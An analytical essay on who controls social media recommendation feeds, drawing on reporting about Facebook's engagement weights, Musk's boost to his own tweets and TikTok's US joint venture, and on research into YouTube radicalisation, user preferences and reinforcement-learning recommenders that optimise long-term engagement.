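In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing the goal of the company's product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

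The company had another motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Facebook's staff never really worked out why, and they feared that people would eventually stop using the site. They created a points system to measure "meaningful social interactions" and ranked posts to produce as many points as possible.

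| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The points system did not distinguish friendly conversations from arguments. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people supposedly say, attracted 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had earned 30 points, the comments would have counted for as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, so he had a reason to dislike the change, but a team of Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about the change's "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

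As Facebook had expected, people spent less time on the site and many publishers lost traffic, which the company had warned them might happen. Breitbart's traffic fell by 46% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But the change worked by the company's own commercial measures. Tests that August showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day.

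Facebook does not seem to have expected the new ranking's effect on politics. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that although they tried to avoid them, "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the site. This case doesn't fit neatly into the Amsterdam commentary's two groups, because the parties were using the feed to influence voters and were also being influenced by it.

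The history of the "angry" reaction is better evidence of what Facebook knew and when. In their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed it from leaked documents. From 2017 Facebook treated each of its five new emoji reactions as worth five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. It also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts.

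Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". This supports de Seta and Friedman's complaint about secrecy, because the true weight was a simple number that the company knew.

One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied that it was possible. People outside the company had noticed something similar, because a 2017 report, which Nieman Lab (2021) recalls, had found that highly political publishers were especially good at making readers angry. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The weight came down slowly:

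| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Employees had proposed a larger cut in July 2019, for "wow" and "haha" as well as "angry", but a plan to apply it worldwide failed at the last minute. Some colleagues had reservations about treating emotions differently. One described anger as a core human emotion, and another thought posts that angered people might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. These concerns are reasonable, but the original weight of five was not neutral either.

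When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were just as active as before. Activity may have held steady partly because people rarely used the reaction. They clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for making the weight given to "angry" reactions sound like a decision to promote anger. Techdirt regards the harm as an unintended consequence, because Facebook gave "love" the same weight. That is a fair description of the 2017 decision, but it is less convincing for 2019, when the company had its own evidence of the harm and left the weight at four.

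### A thousandfold boost for one account

Elon Musk seems to have had a much simpler motive, which was to get more views for his own tweets. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous year, and President Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's got about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand an explanation, and his deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem.

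About 80 people worked on code that multiplied the ranking score of Musk's tweets by 1,000, and they had released it by Monday afternoon. His tweets also skipped the usual filters and the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed.

Such a multiplier can completely override the model's prediction. In the invented example of posts A and B, the highest score was 0.29. A post that almost nobody wanted might score only 0.001, but multiplying that by 1,000 gives 1.0, which would put it in first place even though the model still predicted that people weren't interested.

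Users opened the app to find a dozen or more tweets and replies from Musk. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers were now seeing his tweets. After many people complained, Musk said adjustments were coming, and engineers reduced the multiplier but did not remove it.

Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Fortune, 2023). Platformer relied on unnamed insiders and internal documents, so outside evidence is useful. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected by an Australian researcher that seem to support the report.

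If Platformer is right, Musk's boosting of his own tweets is the clearest example of a feed serving its owner. He told engineers to make his tweets rank higher, and within a day they had. He sent some tweets while on calls with the engineers to check that the change was working. Those involved intended the change in ranking, though they may not have foreseen how much it would annoy users.

The week before, a senior engineer had told Musk that his views were falling partly because people had become less interested in him. Musk fired the engineer. The multiplier could put Musk's tweets in front of people regardless of their interest, but it couldn't make them interested. Twitter's software still ranked everyone else's posts by predicting responses, much as before. The episode shows that an owner can override the system for a favoured account, but it doesn't show that he directs what the system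 does with hundreds of millions of others.

### Who runs TikTok's recommender in the United States

A company can also lose control of all or part of a feed, as TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, may have done. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up TikTok's US business or face a ban. Lawmakers feared, among other things, that the Chinese government could use the app to spread propaganda. Their remedy depended on a recommender doing what its owner wants, since otherwise a new owner would make little difference to what Americans saw. The law therefore prohibited any "operational relationship" between the US business and ByteDance after a sale, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

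In September 2025 White House officials said that Oracle, an American software company, would license a copy of TikTok's algorithm and oversee it (Associated Press, *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm*, 2025). TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture, TikTok USDS, in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%. Other investors hold most of the rest, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would count the venture as foreign-controlled. Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business, has one of the seven seats on the board.

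Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes how the companies divide the work. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis, ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property.

| Responsibility or asset | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Retraining, testing and updating the recommender | The joint venture, using US users' data |
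| Hosting the recommender | Oracle |
| Reviewing source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Content standards and moderation | The joint venture |
| Intellectual property in the algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce, marketing and links to the global app | US companies belonging to TikTok's global business |

The joint venture formally controls and retrains the US recommender. In *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, Gordon (2026) writes that the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years ago.

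How much power the venture has gained depends on what retraining involves. Retraining changes a model's learned parameters, but need not change its objective or the weights on actions. If engineers keep the same code and objective and train the model on the same users' behaviour, it will probably learn to recommend much the same videos. New owners who could choose a different objective would have far more influence over the feed. "Updating" the algorithm might include choosing a new objective, or might mean only installing new versions that ByteDance supplies.

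Senator Ed Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, to ask whether the venture would retrain the core recommender or only parts of it, and which company would design and train each licensed model. He complained that after four months the venture had released little information about its safeguards, and no timetable. He also doubted that reviewing the source code would prevent manipulation. TikTok's algorithms run to an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle had once estimated that a review would take three years. Even with enough time, a reviewer might struggle to tell a small adjustment made for propaganda from one made for profit.

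Markey also raised the possibility that ByteDance could hide a malicious change to the algorithm inside an urgent security update. The venture would then have to install the update quickly, without a proper review, or leave its users exposed while it checked.

In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* concluded that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and "is retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. But the department relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for those points.

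A lawsuit challenging the deal gives a very different account. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), an anonymous former employee and two investors allege that the American and global businesses still share software, machine-learning models and staff, and that ByteDance's employees can still get aggregated data on American users. They too have an interest in the outcome, since the investors own shares in Google's and Facebook's parent companies, and the former employee lost his job and holds ByteDance stock. So far, most of the public evidence about who really runs the recommender comes from people with such an interest.

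It is also unclear whether the new owners foresaw the effects of retraining, because they have disclosed too little about what they changed. But the two sides in the lawsuit disagree only about which company is in charge, and neither suggests that the recommender is.

### Holding the levers without predicting the results

Narayanan makes ranking look much like ordinary engineering, but his view that engineers have little control over its effects is also the best argument against calling the feed a tool. James Barnes, an employee who left Facebook in 2019, agrees with him about the 2018 change. He told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

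Musk's case looks so different partly because engineers could directly set what he wanted, the position of his tweets. Zuckerberg said he wanted people to have more valuable interactions with their friends. Engineers could not set that directly, so they rewarded comments, hoping they would be friendly.

Control over the software was also sometimes weaker than it seemed. Facebook's engineers built a system that demoted some harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with that score would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved, so the system failed to demote the posts that were spreading most.

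Even a demotion that works can have effects that are hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network as people reshared it. Cutting the chance that a user would see the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach to about a tenth. An engineer who had tried only the smaller cut could easily conclude that demotion was useless.

All this counts against de Seta and Friedman's claim that companies know what effects their algorithms are likely to have. They use Facebook's emoji reactions as an example, but Facebook's data scientists did not confirm the harm until two years after the company set the weights. Until then, the company had a warning from an employee, which proved correct, but companies also receive many mistaken warnings.

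People who hold the tool view reasonably reply that ignorance of a side effect excuses a company only until someone discovers it, and that keeping it afterwards is a choice. The best evidence comes from "downstream MSI", a part of Facebook's formula that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests on civic and health information, reducing this boost reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

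Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. He was open to testing the idea but, according to her notes of the meeting, set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By this point Zuckerberg knew about the side effect and had a remedy that had worked on part of the feed, and he chose to give up very little engagement to extend it. His choice makes it hard to argue that the algorithm had escaped the company's control.

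The reply also applies to the angry reaction. Facebook took fourteen months to cut the reaction's weight to zero after the July 2019 proposal, and then found that doing so did not reduce activity. According to the Amsterdam commentary, we should assume that owners use these tools for their own benefit, but here the owner tolerated a harm that seems to have brought it no benefit. A company can still be responsible for a feed in such a case, even if it isn't especially good at using it.

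TikTok may have made a similar choice more deliberately. A letter from Senator Marsha Blackburn and colleagues cites reports that the company withheld a safety change to its recommender from millions of users, including children, to see whether protecting them would hurt its finances. The test alone proves little, because withholding a change from some users is the normal way to learn whether it works. But if the reports are right about its purpose, TikTok already believed the change would protect people and was testing how much money it would lose by making it.

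The reply applies only where a company knows about a harm and has a remedy that is likely to work. Facebook's 2020 cut to the weight on reshares may have backfired. A/B tests can also miss some kinds of damage, so a company may keep a harmful side effect without knowing about it.

Some of Facebook's lack of control over its feed is self-imposed. Narayanan attributes it to two principles that the company's engineers seem to follow. They want the system to be neutral towards any content that isn't close to breaking the rules, and they trust data over human judgement to show what users want. He imagines somebody suggesting that posts about work should rank higher during office hours. An engineer might reply that perhaps people secretly want to goof off at work, and that if they do want posts about work, the algorithm will detect that. The same reasoning leads Facebook to rank health information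 and political news in much the same way as entertainment.

Facebook can depart from these principles when it wants to. In August 2021 it announced wider tests of a feed that put less emphasis on whether people were likely to comment on or share political posts, a change its engineers could have made at any time. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the company felt that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

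The third sense of "self-directing" concerned whether an operator can foresee or correct what its system does. Facebook was poor at foreseeing the effects of its weights but better at correcting them, at least with the angry reaction, where changing one number reduced the harm. The slowest part of that correction was getting executives to agree to it.

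## The case that the feed reflects what its users choose

Facebook has said publicly that its users share responsibility for what appears in their feeds. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice president of global affairs, made this case in a 2021 essay, *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. He compares using Facebook to a couple making dinner, where one partner chooses the ingredients and the other decides what to cook with them. Users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the software puts the resulting posts in order. Each user gets a personal feed, so no editor picks a single front page for millions of readers.

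In the full text, which SmartCompany reprinted, Clegg acknowledges that Facebook's decision makers set the parameters of its algorithms and decide what is acceptable on the site. But he thinks the appetite for sensational posts comes from people, and says generations of newspaper subeditors could confirm this. He adds that Facebook has little reason to feed that appetite, because advertisers don't want to appear next to extreme material. His best argument is that private messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal carry plenty of polarising content without a ranking algorithm. He concludes that "we need to look at ourselves in the mirror". A court has also compared a feed to a mirror.

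The messaging apps show that people will share such material without a recommender, but not how much more of it they see with one. The dinner analogy is a fair description of posts from friends and followed pages. It fits Instagram's Explore less well, because there the software also chooses most of the posts that it ranks.

Clegg had an obvious interest in this argument. He presents Facebook's 2018 ranking change as giving up 50 million hours of use a day for more meaningful interaction, and does not mention the fall in comments that had alarmed its staff. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that he assumes people are rational and make informed decisions. That is a little unfair, since he admits that many people choose sensational content and that users can't see enough of how ranking works. He still held his view after leaving the company,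 telling an Intelligence Squared audience in September 2025 that the charges against social media algorithms were overblown. Outside researchers provide better support for it, much of it concerning YouTube.

### How people reach extreme videos

Critics of YouTube used to say its recommendations led people down "rabbit holes", from ordinary videos to extreme ones. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) measures how often this happened among 1,181 Americans tracked between July and December 2020. A browser extension logged the pages participants visited and saved a copy of each YouTube page, so the researchers could see which recommendations people followed and which they ignored. Using lists from other researchers and monitoring groups, they identified 322 "alternative" channels, such as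 Joe Rogan's, and 290 "extremist" ones, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke.

Only about 15% of participants saw at least one alternative video and 6% saw an extremist one, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who already subscribed to a channel of the same kind (93% for alternative videos and 85% for extremist ones). Viewers also tended to have scored highly for hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier, so the attitude came before the recorded viewing.

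Chen and colleagues then defined a rabbit hole by four conditions, applied them in order, and counted how many visits remained after each.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme kind of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
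| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The 0.01% figure can understate the role of recommendations. Someone who discovers a channel through a recommendation and then subscribes may watch it hundreds of times, but only the visits before subscribing can count as a rabbit hole. The share of people is a better guide, and the 3% of participants who made such a visit are between a seventh and a fifth of everyone who watched any alternative or extremist video. Most of these encounters seem to have led to little further viewing, though, since non-subscribers who saw alternative videos spent an average of about 12 seconds a week on them.

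Subscriptions are good evidence of what somebody wants now, but an earlier recommendation may have prompted them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible people might have become radicalised before the study began. The recommender also gave existing viewers many more alternative videos to choose from, as these made up 48% of the recommendations beside an alternative video.

### Bots that copy real viewers

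Browsing records can't show what the same people would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, worked this out with automated accounts:

1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched between October 2021 and December 2022, from a panel of American desktop users.
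2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same evidence about each of them.
3. One bot carried on with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three took YouTube's suggestions instead. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the last chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
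4. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the bots' second halves.

They define a user's preference by subtraction:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

A positive number means that the person went on to watch more partisan videos than YouTube's suggestions alone would have supplied.

The researchers ran this test in early 2023 on 125 viewing histories, of which 32 were centrist and 93 leaned towards the far right. The result was positive under all three rules. The gap was small for centrists but grew with a person's taste for far-right material. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty such videos would add 0.04 to 0.06. The far right begins at 0.16 on this scale. A further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

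In a second experiment, bots watched a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After 30 to 40 centrist videos, far-right videos had practically disappeared from the sidebar. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones, especially to bots with a longer far-right history. We would expect this from software that responds to recent behaviour, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that YouTube was keeping people with extreme tastes on extreme videos.

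But unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users, these bots followed a fixed rule and could not be influenced by what they watched. The experiment can therefore show whether YouTube's suggestions were more extreme than a person's own path, but not whether years of suggestions had helped to form that path. The real path also included any recommendations that the person had accepted, so the gap isn't a clean measure of "preference". Experiments that change real people's feeds are a better test of whether recommendations alter tastes.

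Both YouTube studies also came after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to promote less "borderline" material. YouTube claimed that the change halved the time people spent watching such videos as a result of recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can now recreate the older version to see whether it behaved differently. If YouTube's claim is right, user choice accounts for as much extreme viewing as it does partly because the operator decided to recommend less of it. The same findings would then also support the view of the feed as a tool.

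### A simulated network with very little ranking

If users cause the trouble, it should appear even on a site without a sophisticated recommender. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built such a site and filled it with 500 simulated users. Each was a large language model playing a respondent to an American election survey, with that person's age, religion, party and other traits. Over 10,000 steps, the users could post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

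The users soon sorted themselves by party. On an index that runs from 0, when people follow the two sides equally, to −1, when they follow only their own, the average was −0.84, so about 92% of follows were within a party. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

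Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. Their standard set-up doesn't quite justify this conclusion. Every timeline had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, and the strangers' posts were chosen from those that had already been reposted a lot. This is a crude popularity ranking, though it makes no predictions about individual users.

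A better test of their conclusion is a version in which the strangers' posts appeared newest first:

| | Popular posts from strangers | Newest posts from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality of followers (0 is equal, 1 is total) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality of reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The ranking had caused much of the inequality but not the division by party, which was no weaker when the ranking was removed. The link between extreme views and influence became stronger. The simulation therefore supports Clegg on political sorting but not on who gets heard. Showing users more posts from the other party made little difference to any of this, because they still engaged mostly with their own side.

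How far these results can be trusted depends on whether language models behave like the people they are playing. A model told that it is a Republican may behave more stereotypically than most Republicans do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 paper whose authors include researchers at Meta, offers some reassurance. In its simulation of 13,835 language-model agents, adding news to the agents' feeds had effects that matched those in a comparable human study in direction and roughly in size. But this comparison tested only whether agents engage with news, which is a much simpler behaviour than choosing whom to follow over thousands of steps.

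### Whether people want what they engage with

Clegg's argument also assumes that users want what they engage with. Economists call the wants that people's behaviour suggests revealed preferences, and the wants people report stated preferences. They usually trust behaviour more, because people can misreport what they want without consequence and like to give respectable answers. Engagement ranking also assumes that behaviour is the better guide to what people want.

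Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the two kinds of preference agree. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while a screen hid them from view. At the same moment the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

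The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers ordinarily vary.

| | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
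| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, which is some support for Clegg. For political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, on the theory that companies keep whatever brings people back.

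The study ran from 11 to 27 February, which overlapped with the boost to Elon Musk's tweets, so that boost, rather than any prediction about the reader, may have put some of the tweets in the ranked sets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is quite different from scrolling through a feed.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more, then used the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as under Twitter's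 ranking, and there were fewer tweets from opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different from those under Twitter's ranking.

Users in this study wanted less anger in political tweets, but they also wanted to hear less from people they disagreed with. A feed that gave them what they asked for might be more one-sided than the one they had. This may be partly because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced attacks on opponents without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The researchers' rule produced that improvement, because the users had rated the tied tweets equally.

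A newer study suggests where users' engagement differs from their wishes. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts X's ranking promoted. They collected the data in September and October 2024.

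The values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with the person's own, so people had chosen whom to follow roughly as Clegg supposes. The values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the person's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

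Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the fit was slightly negative. Somebody who argues with a post she detests may therefore get more posts like it, and argue with those too. The evidence is thin, since only about 7% of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people were replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

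If they are right, the users supplied both the likes and the arguments, but X decided to count a reply for far more than a like. With a different weight, the same behaviour could have produced a feed closer to people's values. This is a problem for any claim that a feed simply reflects its users, because their actions often conflict and the operator has to choose among them.

### Sharing control without losing responsibility

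Users, creators, operators and models all shape the feed, so it may be a mistake to look for a single party in control. Creators' choices affect even people who use a chronological feed.

Mbioh (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Kent, argues in *Beyond possessive agency* that British and European law treats agency, the capacity to act and decide, as something each person has inside them, and treats a platform as a separate tool. The law then protects people by giving them more choices, such as consenting to data collection or opting out of personalised recommendations. Mbioh thinks this misses what happens on TikTok or YouTube. A recommender learns from millions of people, tries unfamiliar videos on some of them and uses their reactions to choose for others. What a person does next therefore depends on the system and its other users as well as on that person. Mbioh calls this "intra-action",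 a term from the theorist Karen Barad, meaning that the user's agency takes shape in the encounter with the system and did not exist complete beforehand.

A program can predict engagement accurately without directing anybody. Users respond to so few recommendations that a program that always predicted "no response" would be right more than 99% of the time on most platforms. The claim that recommenders can predict engagement with over 90% accuracy therefore doesn't support the part of the argument that rests on it, which is that predicting people and directing them become practically the same thing.

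Although users choose each video, it would be odd to say that they choose where the recommendations eventually lead them. This matters most for people in trouble. Mbioh gives the example of somebody with depression who is wondering whether to stop taking medication. Depending on small signals, such as how long they pause on a video, the recommender might lead them to sound medical advice or to a community hostile to psychiatry.

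This view risks letting everyone blame someone else, because it assigns agency to the whole arrangement. Mbioh asks who the law's subject would then be and calls for "relational governance", which is hard to turn into a rule about who must change what. Mbioh thinks publishing more about how the system works would not be enough, because the effect arises from the interaction and there is no fixed procedure to disclose.

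But when users and operators share control, both can still be responsible, and one can be more responsible than the other. When a road accident has several causes, we still consider what each driver could see and whether they could have stopped. Graff applies a similar standard to companies, based on whether a harm was predictable and whether the company could have refrained, even if it wasn't the only cause. An operator can measure how a weight affects millions of people and change it for all of them, while a user who hides a post or unfollows an account mostly affects one feed.

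Clegg concedes that the couple in his analogy both know what is going into the dinner, whereas Facebook's users can't see enough of how their feed is made. Somebody who replies to an infuriating post probably thinks she is objecting to it, and only the operator can know that the software has counted her reply as a reason to show her more posts like it.

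## Do deployed systems plan ahead or only predict the next response?

Russell's argument applies only to a recommender that is rewarded for what people do later. Many ranking formulas, including the one X has published, add up only the predicted responses to a single post, so they don't count later behaviour. But since 2018 several companies have described live systems that do count it, or that appear to because they use reinforcement learning.

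To judge these systems, we need to know what they were rewarded for and how long after a recommendation a response could still count. We also need to know whether their records of a user would reflect a change in taste. A history of recent clicks usually does, because people click on different things when their interests change.

### Notifications and videos, 2018–2019

Facebook's best-known early example of planning ahead concerned notifications rather than the feed. Facebook used to decide which notifications to push to people's phones with a weighted score, like the one for posts, that combined the predicted chances of a click and of a meaningful interaction. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that this missed effects that appeared long after the decision to send. The replacement system assigns rewards for interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for each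 notification sent. It estimates the long-term total if Facebook sends a notification and if Facebook drops it, and sends it if the total for sending is higher by a large enough margin.

The system's record consists of features of the person and the notification, but the paper does not list them. The model was retrained daily on the results of its own decisions. In a live test it performed as well as the old system at first and soon did better. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity but give no percentage, and they don't say how much less weight the system gives to later responses. A similar model, used for people who manage Facebook pages, was trained on several weeks of data so that it could learn from slow responses.

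Horizon also included a diagnostic tool relevant to the incentive to steer. Before any training, it checks whether at least one recorded feature both depends on the system's actions and helps to predict the reward. If none does, the problem fails the check, because planning needs such a feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that reinforcement learning adds nothing over ordinary prediction if no feature helps to predict the next state.

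Such a feature may be harmless. For example, someone who has had five notifications this morning is probably less likely to open a sixth. But the tool checks for the same kind of path that Kasirzadeh and Evans drew in their diagram, from the system's action, through a change in the user's situation, to a later reward. They considered that path a hazard when it ran through the user's interests, while Facebook's engineers took the absence of any such path as a sign that somebody had set up the problem wrongly.

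YouTube used reinforcement learning to help choose which videos to recommend. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of several programs that picked candidate videos for a separate model to rank. REINFORCE is a standard algorithm that makes a choice more likely the more reward follows it. In this program, the reward reflected clicks and other activity over the next 4–10 hours. A neural network updated a summary of each user as they watched, to track changes in their interests.

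The largest gain in the live tests was a 0.85% rise in viewing time, which came from adjusting the algorithm to account for YouTube showing several videos at once. Both groups in that test had the same reward and horizon. The paper shows that YouTube ran a recommender with a horizon of several hours, but not that the horizon made any difference.

A later YouTube experiment did isolate the horizon. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, present a method called SlateQ, which they tested on YouTube's homepage for three weeks. The control group's ranking model estimated immediate engagement. The test group's model had the same structure and inputs, including each user's past behaviour, but estimated long-term engagement instead. It learned from this sum:

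value of a clicked video = engagement now + discount × sum over the next homepage of (chance of choosing each video × its estimated value)

Suppose a video gets 5 minutes of viewing now. The next homepage offers one video worth 20 minutes, which the user has a 30% chance of choosing, and another worth 10 minutes, with a 10% chance. Ignoring the discount, the first video is worth 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 minutes. If watching it made the user like the 20-minute video more, raising the 30% to 40%, the first video would be worth 14 minutes. A change in the user's taste can therefore raise the score even though the formula has no term for taste.

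Engagement time per session rose consistently in the test group, but Ie and colleagues plot the increase without giving a figure. They also cap the horizon at an undisclosed number of days. The gain may not have come from changing users. In their simulations, the long-horizon systems did better largely because they recommended higher-quality items, which kept sessions going, while the short-horizon system recommended items that were merely appealing.

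Both YouTube systems were also weaker planners than their rewards suggest. Each round of training in effect scored a recommendation by what had followed it under earlier versions of the software. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender made up for its early losses only by later switching to different posts. A plan like that would be hard to find in one round of training, because the older software wouldn't have made the switch. Repeated rounds might still produce it gradually.

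### Kuaishou's reward for coming back sooner

The clearest published case of long-horizon optimisation comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to shorten the time between visits to the app. It minimises the total of these gaps over an unlimited series of future visits, with each gap counting 5% less than the one before. The fifteenth gap, which is two weeks away for somebody who opens the app once a day, therefore counts about half as much as the first.

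In the hypothetical example of the partisan item, steering became worthwhile once the discount factor exceeded 0.63. Kuaishou's system uses a discount factor of 0.95. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first applies to days and the second to visits, but a system with Kuaishou's horizon could certainly benefit from a change that took a few visits to bring about.

Each time the app asks for more videos, Kuaishou's software chooses eight new weights, each between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. It then picks the six videos with the highest weighted sums. By contrast, Facebook's staff argued for more than a year about the weight on one emoji. People at Kuaishou still chose the eight predictions, the permitted range and the goal.

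This limits how the system could steer users. It might learn to favour videos that lead people to follow creators, because someone who follows more creators has more reason to return. It could hardly single out a political position unless videos expressing that position happened to attract an unusual mix of responses. The system's record of the user contains their age, gender and location, statistics on their past behaviour, and their reactions to videos from the last three requests. A change in taste would show up in this record fairly quickly.

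After 100 days of live testing, people with the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than a comparison group, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The comparison group's weights came from an automatic search, so the test didn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead. A simulation built from Kuaishou's logs isolated that effect by comparing two simple versions of the system. Simulated users returned after 2.00 days on average with the version that accounted for only the next gap between visits, and after 1.96 days with the one that also accounted for later gaps.

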